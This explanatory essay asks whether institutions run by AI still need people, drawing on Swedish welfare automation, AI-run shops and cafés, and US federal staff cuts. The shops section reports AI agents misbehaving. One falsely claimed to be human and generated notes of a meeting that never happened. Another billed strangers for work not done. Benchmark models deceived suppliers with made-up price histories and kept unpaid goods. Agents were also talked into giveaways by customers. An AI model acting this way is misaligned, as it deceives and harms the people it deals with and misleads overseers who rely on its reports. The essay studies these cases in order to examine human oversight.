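# Whether institutions run by AI still need people to maintain them

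## What people do to keep an institution going

Institutions such as government agencies, firms, courts, armies and states are lasting organisations, or sets of enforced rules, that outlast the people who work in them. All of them have so far needed people. Clerks process the files, technicians fix the computers, managers revise the procedures, taxpayers or customers supply the money, and officers carry out orders or sometimes refuse them. AI can now do a growing part of this work, and some governments plan to hand over a great deal of it. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. The plan keeps the civil service, and a companion programme will train 80,000 federal employees, according to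 the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Even so, the plan raises the question of whether an institution run largely by AI could keep itself going without people. If it could, would whoever controls it become harder to remove, and could people still change it or stop it?

Theories of institutions have mostly taken human involvement for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* describes such organisations as structures of interlocking roles "occupied by human persons". It also distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. Judges make up the US Supreme Court, for example, while citizens' acceptance of the court's authority maintains it. AI could in principle do the judges' work, but the court would still need citizens to accept its authority.

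Management scholars use the term "institutional work", coined by Thomas Lawrence and Roy Suddaby in 2006, for purposeful action that creates, maintains or disrupts institutions. Gidley and Palmer (2021), in *Institutional Work*, reviewed 452 articles on the subject and found that maintaining appeared in 44 titles, creating in 28 and disrupting in 12. In the broad sense that matters for AI, maintenance covers running an institution day to day, repairing it, adapting it to new conditions, and securing money, authority and obedience. An operator is anyone who does any of this work, such as a clerk, technician, soldier or manager.

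### Five jobs in a benefits office

Trelleborg, an industrial town of around 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the first municipality in the country to let software decide applications for social assistance, the payment for people not covered by other kinds of support. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, studied the office between 2017 and 2019 through interviews with its politicians, managers and caseworkers. The office uses robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules to do what a clerk does at a screen. A manager said the office had filmed a caseworker and programmed the robot from the film. The robot logs into the case system as a caseworker would, copies the figures from the application form and checks them against other agencies' records. Around 10 percent of Swedish municipalities now use such software in social assistance, according to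 *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* (2024). Because the software is much simpler than an AI agent, each human job is easy to identify.

The software took over the job of running the routine. By the municipality's own figures, it handled 85% of digital applications at least in part and 30% from start to finish. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020) reports that first-time applicants meet a caseworker and then reapply every month. The software compares their income and expenses with the previous month's, pulls in tax and student-loan data, and decides. Decisions that could take two days before automation could take less than a minute with it. If neither a clerk nor a machine did this work, recipients would receive no benefits at the next monthly renewal.

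Repair is less visible, and an office can neglect it for longer. The Trelleborg code contained the names and social security numbers of about 250 people, apparently since 2017. This emerged only after a journalist, Freddi Ramel, won a court ruling that the code was an official document, and the municipality released it without screening it first. The leak had not interrupted any payments. When nobody does repairs, an institution typically carries on while faults accumulate, until one of them stops routine work or someone from outside investigates.

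Institutions need to adapt when their rules no longer fit, even if nothing has broken. If an applicant's situation changes significantly from one month to the next, Trelleborg's software stops and forwards the file to a caseworker. People also had to adapt the rules. The office at first trusted applicants to state their rent without proof. It then considered asking for a contract, though it knew that some tenants could not produce a formal one. In May 2019, it made certain documents compulsory for new applications.

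AI itself now creates unforeseen situations. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 potential cases across 11 jurisdictions in which claims or requests surged because AI had made them easy to write. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to stop most such floods, but the quickest remedies, such as fees, often make access less equal. An office that never adapted would keep applying its old rules correctly while the queue grew. To adapt, the office needs somebody to decide how much access to give up for a shorter queue, because the old rules don't specify this.

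A benefits office also has to get money and authority from outside. States have relied on citizens for taxes, labour and military service (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025), and even tax collection depends on widespread voluntary compliance. In Trelleborg, authority was less secure than money. In 2020, Swedish law gave the power to decide to municipal committees, which could delegate it to an employee. Only Trelleborg and its lawyers held that a committee could also delegate it to software. Payments stop if the money is cut off, whereas software that loses its authority still produces decisions, but a court can set them aside.

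The remaining job is obeying or refusing orders. When Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, and most never came back. A union representative told AlgorithmWatch that they doubted the automated part was legal. They also feared that an office focused on getting people into work would miss other problems, such as the welfare of children. By early 2020 Kungsbacka had still not fully automated decisions, though it is unclear whether the walkout or the legal doubt explains this. Kulveit and colleagues extend the point to police and soldiers, who can also question an order or decline to carry it out. The institution stops if everyone refuses, but it runs more smoothly when nobody can, and bad orders then take effect immediately. Refusal is therefore unusual among these jobs, because an incumbent (the person or group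 now in control) may be glad if nobody does it.

### Fewer staff, no staff, no way to change it

People who argue about automated institutions often confuse the claims that an institution needs fewer staff, that it needs no one, and that no one can change it. The Trelleborg office is an example of how much these claims differ.

The benefits department did come to need fewer staff, at least for deciding claims. The Eticas Foundation, relying on earlier work by AlgorithmWatch, reports that it went from 11 caseworkers to 3. That figure is secondhand and may overstate the town's overall saving, since Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that many caseworkers had turned to helping applicants find jobs. The department still needed caseworkers to review complicated refusals, hear appeals and help develop the software. Refusals were much harder to program than approvals, because a refusal can have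 many grounds and the office must justify it. About two in three monthly reapplications still went to a person.

So a headcount is a poor guide to dependence on people, which is how badly an institution would fail if its workers, taxpayers or soldiers stopped cooperating. A walkout by the last three caseworkers could have stopped every case that the software could not finish. But three people are easier to replace than eleven, which makes the institution less dependent on them.

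A more capable system in the same office could write its own refusals, hear appeals, repair its faults and revise its procedures. The office would then need no caseworkers. An institution is self-perpetuating if it can secure everything it needs to keep operating without people choosing to supply it. This office still would not be, because politicians could decline to fund it. A permanent endowment would remove that dependence, but the municipality could still change the office if it kept the legal power and the technical means to rewrite the rules or shut the system down. A designer could decide separately whether an institution can survive without people's help and whether it can resist their interference.

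An institution full of people can also be extremely hard to change. Entrenchment is a rise in the cost or difficulty of replacing an incumbent or changing an institution's rules. (Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.) Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, through legal barriers to change, from functional entrenchment, through politics. Their example of functional entrenchment is the US Social Security benefits programme. Congress could legally repeal it, but the programme created supporters who fight off attempts to cut it, as President Franklin Roosevelt had intended.

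Software can also make a scheme harder for outsiders to change, while the people in charge can still change it freely. Simon Vinge, chief economist of a Swedish union for professionals, asked the municipality of Trelleborg in June 2018 how its system reached decisions. More than a year later, after a complaint to the parliamentary ombudsman, the municipality sent some screenshots and a flow chart. When the source code became public, it ran to 136,000 lines of rules across 127 files, some of them apparently out of use. Vinge said that access to the code made no difference, and it is hard to campaign against a rule without being able to find it. Meanwhile, the municipality went on adjusting the system as it liked.

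The most important thing is who has an override, meaning a person's working ability to stop, reverse or change what an automated system does. This differs from having a human in the loop, where a person must approve or review an automated decision. About a third of Trelleborg's decisions had no human in the loop, but applicants who were refused could appeal, and caseworkers would then look at the case. This was a real override, but it covered only the refusals that people contested. Mistakes in an applicant's favour had to wait for the office's random checks, which normally covered one application in ten. Help-desk staff would explain how to appeal but would not write the appeal, which put applicants who struggled with forms at a disadvantage. The override also depends on caseworkers still knowing how to assess a claim by hand.

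### Two expectations

There are two broad expectations about what happens to people's influence as the five jobs pass to AI, and they point in opposite directions.

On one view, institutions answer to people largely because they need them. Rulers who need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers have to keep those people at least somewhat content. When AI does the work instead, rulers lose that incentive, and automation entrenches whoever is already in charge. Kulveit and colleagues call people's resulting loss of influence gradual disempowerment. On this view, votes and laws might remain in place but give people less and less influence.

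The other expectation is that automation makes skilled people matter more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University gives two reasons to expect this in bureaucracies. First, statistical models, including the language models behind today's AI agents, trade worse performance in rare situations for good average performance. An official who meets a strange case can use it to refine their understanding of the policy, while an algorithm may apply the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Second, much bureaucratic work consists of trading off aims that can't be measured on a common scale, as when US planners in the Second World War had to weigh military needs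 against civilian ones.

The point about trade-offs should hold for longer than the point about rare cases. Better AI systems could handle rare cases less badly, but they would not supply a common measure for aims that lack one. Even so, it follows only that somebody or something must choose between the aims, and an incumbent might be happy to let software choose.

The two expectations are compatible. Trelleborg's caseworkers kept the difficult files, as the second would predict, and fewer of them were left to walk out, as the first would predict. Each remaining operator can become more important even as people as a whole become less important. Much then depends on whether the difficult work left to people keeps shrinking, and on whether the last operators side with the incumbent. Someone the institution cannot do without can check the incumbent, but may prefer to serve them.

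To tell which expectation fits a particular institution, we need to know which of the five jobs AI took over and what still depended on people, including people outside the institution who supplied its money and authority. We also need to know whether the change benefited the incumbent, the operators, the public, or perhaps the company that sold the software. Finally, we need to know who could have used an override in practice, and whether anyone did. This last question is often the hardest to answer, since an unused override may mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed a problem, or that nobody dared to intervene. Even for Trelleborg, there is little evidence on this point. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen describe the appeal route step by step, but they interviewed no applicants and did not examine whether the decisions, or the appeals against them, were fair.

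## Shops run by AI agents

The software in Trelleborg applies rules that people wrote, but an AI agent running a shop has to decide what to sell, find suppliers, set prices and deal with whoever turns up, so even a tiny shop involves all five jobs. Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety by letting agents run real businesses, have put agents in charge of shops several times. The agents made nearly all the everyday decisions, but most of the businesses lost money and people often had to step in.

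### Project Vend

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. For physical work such as restocking, it had to email Andon Labs, which charged by the hour. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

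Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, but it passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes for fun, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Customers also talked it into handing out discount codes. After one customer pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

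A second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes several months in which Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The newer models probably helped, but Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

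Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. They sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff intervened regularly. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1.

Customers at these companies tried to trick the agents most days, so failures came faster than they would in an ordinary shop, though ordinary shops also have customers who want goods for free. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

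### A boutique, a café and some start-ups

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders within two weeks of the opening. By mid-August the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers there.

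Andon Labs had also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started competently, arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and obtaining permits for outdoor seating, but handled daily ordering much worse. Some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Andon Labs suspects that old orders drop out of Mona's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, leaving Mona with no record of having placed them.

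By May, the café had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of just over $21,000, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) notes that much of the money went on one-off costs. Sales did not pick up. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

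Several trials in 2026 used newer models for a few days each. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took over a live phone app for 24 hours. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447. In the company's next trial, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours, and none earned anything. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, and it then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another was idle for more than 40 hours straight.

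The most recent trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra spent very little and came first, with no sales and an average loss of $89. A service printing funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

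It is hard to know how much of this to blame on the agents, because nobody gave a human shopkeeper the same premises and budget for comparison. Many new cafés lose money in their first months, and few businesses of any kind turn a profit in 77 hours. Losses also matter less for a public agency, which is funded by taxes. The forgotten orders and abandoned decisions are more relevant, because an agency that lost track of its commitments would be in trouble however well funded it was.

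### What people still did

The agents took over routine operations more fully than any other job, except for the physical work. At Andon Market, human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers", which Fortune (2026) points out doesn't rule out humans doing physical work. Robots may eventually do some of that work. In November 2026, six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store in Shanghai, though two did not perform well enough to stay on, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026).

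People mostly had to fix the problems, and the hard part was often noticing them. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs finally told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. The case is evidence that the shop couldn't enforce its own rules without help, though headlines presented it as the first time an AI had fired someone. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

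Claudius recovered from one fault without anyone repairing it. For about a day in 2025, it claimed to be a human who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. It then generated notes of a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. In the notes, someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. After that, Claudius went back to work. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or why it ended, so nobody could count on Claudius to recover that way again.

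People also did most of the adapting. Claudius started taking pre-orders after a customer suggested it, but people compared the first phase with the second, worked out why the shop was losing money, and supplied new tools, new instructions and better models. People also caught rules that the agents had missed. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures.

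The businesses got their money and authority from their owners. Andon Labs signed the lease on Andon Market, covers its losses and legally employs its staff, on guaranteed pay. A worker or landlord with a grievance therefore has a company to take to court. Even a one-agent business needs somebody in this position. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes one that started with $100, where a person had to open the accounts because an AI legally cannot. In the vending business, Andon Labs staff paid out refunds by hand. Once, when they were slow to reply, the chief executive agent filled its log with messages about a "nuclear payment crisis" and created many pointless tasks.

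The last job, refusing bad orders, was the most effective safeguard. Someone with a profile copied from an Andon Labs employee persuaded one agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to approve every purchase. Staff also stopped an email in which an agent offered to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They could refuse safely because they worked for Andon Labs rather than the agent. By August 2025, Andon Labs had not seen an agent refuse maintenance or a shutdown. People could therefore override the agents, and often did, but that power belonged to the shops' owner, and customers and baristas could only complain.

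### Finishing a project and keeping a firm going

These results are surprising given what the same models can do on single pieces of work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Three weeks later, the same model started its five businesses in Andon Labs' trial, and all five lost money.

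These results are consistent because running a firm differs from completing a freelance project. A freelance client has already decided what they want and set aside money for it, and somebody checks the work when the project ends. If the agent does badly, the damage is limited to that project. A firm has to find its own clients and decide what is worth doing. Its mistakes also carry over, so it still owes store credit it sold days earlier, and a policy it forgot can still be missing months later. The index counts successes, so an agent could fail at more than half the projects and still set a record, whereas one failure can put a firm out of business.

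Simulated businesses come closer to testing whether AI agents can run a shop without human help. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with software playing the customers and suppliers. It starts with $500 and must deal with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, the best result as of September 2026. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. The best agents can therefore keep a simulated business running for a year without being rescued, but they make about a quarter of the human estimate.

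Some of that money came from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The benchmark counts the proceeds as profit. A real supplier could sue or stop delivering, and a real firm would then need a person to resolve the dispute.

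### How long between rescues

Even an agent that runs a shop without serious trouble on 99 days out of 100 will almost certainly need help from a person within a year. If each day carries a 1% chance of an error that only a human can fix, and the days are independent, the chance of getting through a year without such an error is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%.

If the daily chance of needing a rescue falls to 0.1%, the chance of a year without one rises to about 69%. The agent can achieve this by making a tenth as many errors, or by making as many as before and repairing nine out of ten itself. If errors occur with daily probability *p* and the agent repairs a fraction *r* of them, the chance of needing a rescue on any day is *p*(1 − *r*). The results for *p* = 1% are as follows.

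| Share of errors the system repairs | Daily chance of needing a rescue | Average time between rescues | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 days | 2.6% |
| Half | 0.5% | 200 days | 16% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 days | 69% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 10,000 days (about 27 years) | 96% |

If a shop has a 0.1% chance of needing a rescue each day, its chance of going ten years without one is 2.6%. For an even chance of going a century without one, the daily chance would have to be about 1 in 53,000.

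The 1% is only an illustration, since neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a rate of rescues per day. The assumption that repairs work equally well on every error is also doubtful, because an agent is least likely to repair the errors it can't detect. Adding a second agent helps little if it runs on the same model, as Claudius's chief executive showed. Some faults also disable the reporting of faults. For example, Running Unattended notes in its log that a session that has died cannot report that it is dead. A separate monitoring program could raise the alarm, but it would need to be monitored too.

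If the shops rarely needed rescuing, they would take much less labour to run but would still depend on people. At one rescue every 100 days, a shop would need three or four a year. If each took a working day, one person could look after about 60 shops. This works as long as the shops fail at different times. Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. A faulty update to a shared model could stop all 60 shops at once, leaving one person to rescue them all.

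## US federal agencies after the staff cuts of 2025

Andon Labs gave AI agents whole businesses to run and sent in people when something went wrong. The US federal government began instead with agencies run by people. Its workforce shrank by more than a tenth in 2025, and some agencies then turned to AI to help them cope. Unlike a shop, an agency can't go bankrupt, so the signs that it has too few people are unanswered phones and growing backlogs.

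### How many people left, and why

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, collected figures from 22 major agencies. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) puts their civilian workforce at about 2.27 million at the end of 2024 and 2.01 million in January 2026, a fall of 11.3%. About 378,000 people left and the agencies hired 127,000. The Department of Education shrank by 45.6%, Agriculture by 17.7% and Homeland Security by 0.9%.

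The decline in the federal workforce slowed in 2026. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) analysed government personnel records and found that the permanent workforce shrank by roughly another 20,000 between January and August. In *Workforce Changes* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, reports a net fall of 258,108 employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, though some Defense Department data are missing.

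These figures contain no evidence that agencies cut posts because AI was already doing the work. GAO found that 83% of those who left had retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who took "deferred resignation", an offer to quit in return for several months on full pay. Layoffs made up about 2%. GAO's eight categories of departure do not show whether software had taken over a job, so the totals could include a small number of posts lost to AI. But the president had ordered agencies to shrink, and OPM attributes the fall in staff to the hiring freeze, layoffs and incentives to leave. An agency that replaced people with AI would choose the posts that software could fill, whereas under deferred resignation employees largely decided which posts became empty.

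Agencies have since refilled some of the posts. *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM disputed the analysis behind that figure and said about 85% of those who took the offer were not replaced. The two figures are compatible, since OPM counts about 141,000 people who took the offer, and 15% of that is about 21,000. Some kinds of hiring have almost stopped. By August 2026, according to Haddad, the government had hired one food inspector that year, compared with the usual 290 or so, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six disability claims examiners, compared with about 1,000. These hiring figures don't show whether software has taken over the work or nobody is doing it.

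### The tax agency

Auditors have examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, more closely than any other agency. Its inspector general, TIGTA (2026), counted 31,273 departures and about 2,000 new hires in the year to January 2026, a net staff reduction of 28%.

AI came in mainly after staff had left. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the IRS was already using AI before the cuts and had 126 uses in operation or development by June 2025. Its AI workforce shrank substantially between January and May 2025. The Treasury, its parent department, announced a new AI strategy in July, and in August it told its IT organisations to build approved AI tools into their work immediately. Axios' *IRS staffing crunch could slow tax refunds, watchdog report says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working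 on AI to relieve call centres. By October the head of the IRS was promoting an "AI-first IRS", according to Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026).

The cuts also removed many of the people who could have made AI work at the IRS. The agency's research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. They included experts whom the agency dismissed because they were still on probation, some of whom it later rehired. The team overseeing AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors. Another team lost half its staff and two staffing contracts, and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. About 40% of the agency's IT staff left in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

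Some of the AI was also of little use without staff in other departments. One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because there might be nobody left to carry out the audits. Auditors also help to maintain the agency's models, which have to be retrained on data from audits when tax laws change. Fewer audits produce less of that data.

Even so, the vast majority of taxpayers filed their returns and got refunds without significant delay in 2026, according to Hussein (2026), *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff*. Erin Collins, the national taxpayer advocate, found that better technology and automation had helped prevent a meltdown. Transferred workers helped too. After more than 11,000 workers had left the division that serves taxpayers, the IRS involuntarily transferred 1,173 others into it, according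 to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA*.

Taxpayers with a problem did much worse. The IRS answered 59% of calls on its main account lines, 34% on its compliance lines and 19% on the line for victims of identity theft. More than 500,000 of those victims faced an average wait of about 20 months. This long-standing delay predates the cuts, but they left fewer people to reduce it. People caught in an automated mistake rely partly on someone answering the phone to get it overridden.

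Backlogs also grew. TIGTA (2026) found that by December 2025 unfinished work in key IRS return-processing programmes was 129% above its pre-pandemic level, and attributed the recent increase to staff reductions and a government shutdown. The total rose from 1.9 million items at the start of the 2026 filing season to 2.4 million by the end of February, FedScoop reports, although some increase is normal at that time of year. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as auditors left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. That loss matters beyond the IRS because the IRS collects money for every other agency.

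*IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that TIGTA considers the IRS's current headcount "consistent with historical staffing", but also that the cuts were rapid and many experienced employees left. New recruits don't quickly replace that experience. Haddad found that 821 of the 822 tax examiners the government hired between January and August 2026 were on temporary or fixed-term contracts.

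There is much less evidence about errors. According to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), the IRS warned in an internal report in December 2025 that it would start the filing season with too few staff or undertrained staff, which could lead to mistakes. More than a quarter of the entries in the agency's AI inventory did not explain what benefit it expected, so it often had no starting point for judging the results. This makes it hard to tell whether the software makes more mistakes than the people whose work it is covering.

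### "Untenable"

A shortage of staff also affects who is available to check the AI. On 21 October 2026, at a technology conference in Washington, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He said that after the cutbacks the department lacked the staff and contract support: "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He said agents would have to do the work and then report back.

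Rojas wanted these agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and to run without a person only if the agency has a good framework for managing risk and has analysed its networks. Rojas also wanted the agency to have a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the internet. The agency would monitor its networks and tools continuously, on the "zero-trust" principle that no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network.

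Limits like these can replace part of an approver's work. If an agent has no power to delete files, nobody needs to veto deletions. Limits are less useful when an agent has permission to do something and does it badly. The agent running the Stockholm café, for example, was allowed to order the eggs that nobody there could cook. Somebody who understands the work has to read the agent's reports to catch such mistakes. Under Rojas's approach, people review decisions after they are made instead of before, which saves labour only if they check less than they used to.

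Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. Phogat supports keeping humans in the loop, thinks the security threat from AI is real, and said that anyone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. On this view, an agency would still be responsible for what its AI agent did, even if it had lacked the staff to check the agent.

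The officials may disagree partly because their departments lost such different shares of their staff. Agriculture lost more than a sixth of its workforce in 2025, while Homeland Security, which includes Customs and Border Protection, lost less than 1%. But two people's remarks at a conference are weak evidence of how either department uses AI.

Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, while the department's workforce shrank by 13.4% in 2025. If the estimate is right, the chatbot makes up for well under half of the lost working time.

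### When requests get cheaper

While agencies were losing staff, AI was making it easier for the public to send them requests. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 possible cases of public services receiving more or longer requests because of AI. For each of 12 countries, including the United States, a language model with web search listed services that might be affected in 13 areas, such as taxation and justice. The 84 cases were the ones, out of 2,288 candidates, that had a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to produce, evidence that requests had changed accordingly, and a statement from officials or another reputable source that AI was responsible. A person checked every case before it went into the final collection.

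Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surges. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, but they could be wrong, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Only 25 cases have figures over time. The search covered only services with a problem, so it can't show how common the problem is. It may also have missed cases, because officials can recognise AI more easily in a long letter than in a short online form. The collection is good evidence that officials in many countries believe AI is adding to their work, but it gives little indication of how much.

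Agencies can expect more work if AI makes applying easier, because people apply for something when they think the likely benefit is worth the trouble. Similarly, before AI agents existed, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. Many public services already run close to capacity and have a legal duty to process whatever arrives.

Requests also became more complicated in 90% of the cases. German social courts received some letters that were more than 4,000 pages long. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil cases, compared complaints it flagged as AI-written with complaints from before AI writing tools were available. Among complaints not written on a standard form, the flagged ones had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than the earlier ones. A court has to check those citations whether a person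 or an AI wrote them.

Agencies can use AI to process requests too, but it has to save a lot of staff time just to keep up with the added work. The staff time an agency needs is the number of requests times the work each one takes times the share of that work left to people. If a court's caseload rises by 55%, as it did in some German social courts in 2025, AI has to take over about 35% of the work on each case to keep staff time level. If each case also takes 20% more work, the figure is 46%. An agency that has already cut its staff has to save even more time per case.

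Agencies can also limit the requests that reach them. Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21, usually to handle a single step, and made requests harder to submit in 14. In 13 they redesigned part of the service, always in a small way. The strain so far has been moderate. *The New Pro Se* gives some reason to think redesign can help, since flagged complaints on standard forms were no denser in citations than older ones. But larger redesigns need experienced staff and can take years.

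Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services where money is at stake and the paperwork is hard, such as court claims and tax returns. The IRS has some protection because each person files only one return a year, but people can send it any number of letters. According to GAO, the IRS's backlog of taxpayer correspondence was already above pre-pandemic levels in 2025, and the agency had no plan to reduce it.

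### Whether AI wears institutions down

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI does deeper damage than any backlog, because it erodes people's expertise, cuts short decision-making and reduces people's contact with one another. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". In their account, an institution survives because it can adapt to new circumstances while people still accept its decisions as legitimate. Adapting depends on people who work together and are willing to take intellectual risks and challenge the way things are done, and AI weakens the knowledge and relationships they need to do this. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, explains that AI has this effect even when it works as intended and no one misuses it. More accurate models would therefore not solve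 the problem.

Federal agencies are an imperfect test of this argument, because Hartzog and Silbey write about institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press, which they distinguish from organisations. The IRS is an organisation, though the rule of law depends partly on organisations like it.

The damage they describe occurred at the IRS, but AI was not the main cause. The agency lost a great deal of expertise when experienced people left, mostly before the push for an "AI-first" agency. Many taxpayers could not reach a person because too few staff were answering the phones. Rojas's proposal fits the argument best, since an agent that acts first and reports later leaves no point at which a person decides, but even he gave a lack of staff as the reason for it. AI may also have brought some people closer to public institutions by helping them make claims they would once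 have found too difficult.

A narrower version of the argument is more plausible: even if AI did not push the experts out, it could make leaders less willing to replace them. Officials who expect software to do the work have less reason to hire and train beginners, and in time nobody would know the work well enough to correct the software. The near-absence of permanent hiring at the IRS fits this argument, but a hiring freeze alone would produce the same figures. An agency that adopted AI heavily and kept all its staff would be a much better test, because budget cuts could not explain a loss of expertise there.

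## Pilots and endoscopists: whether people can take the work back

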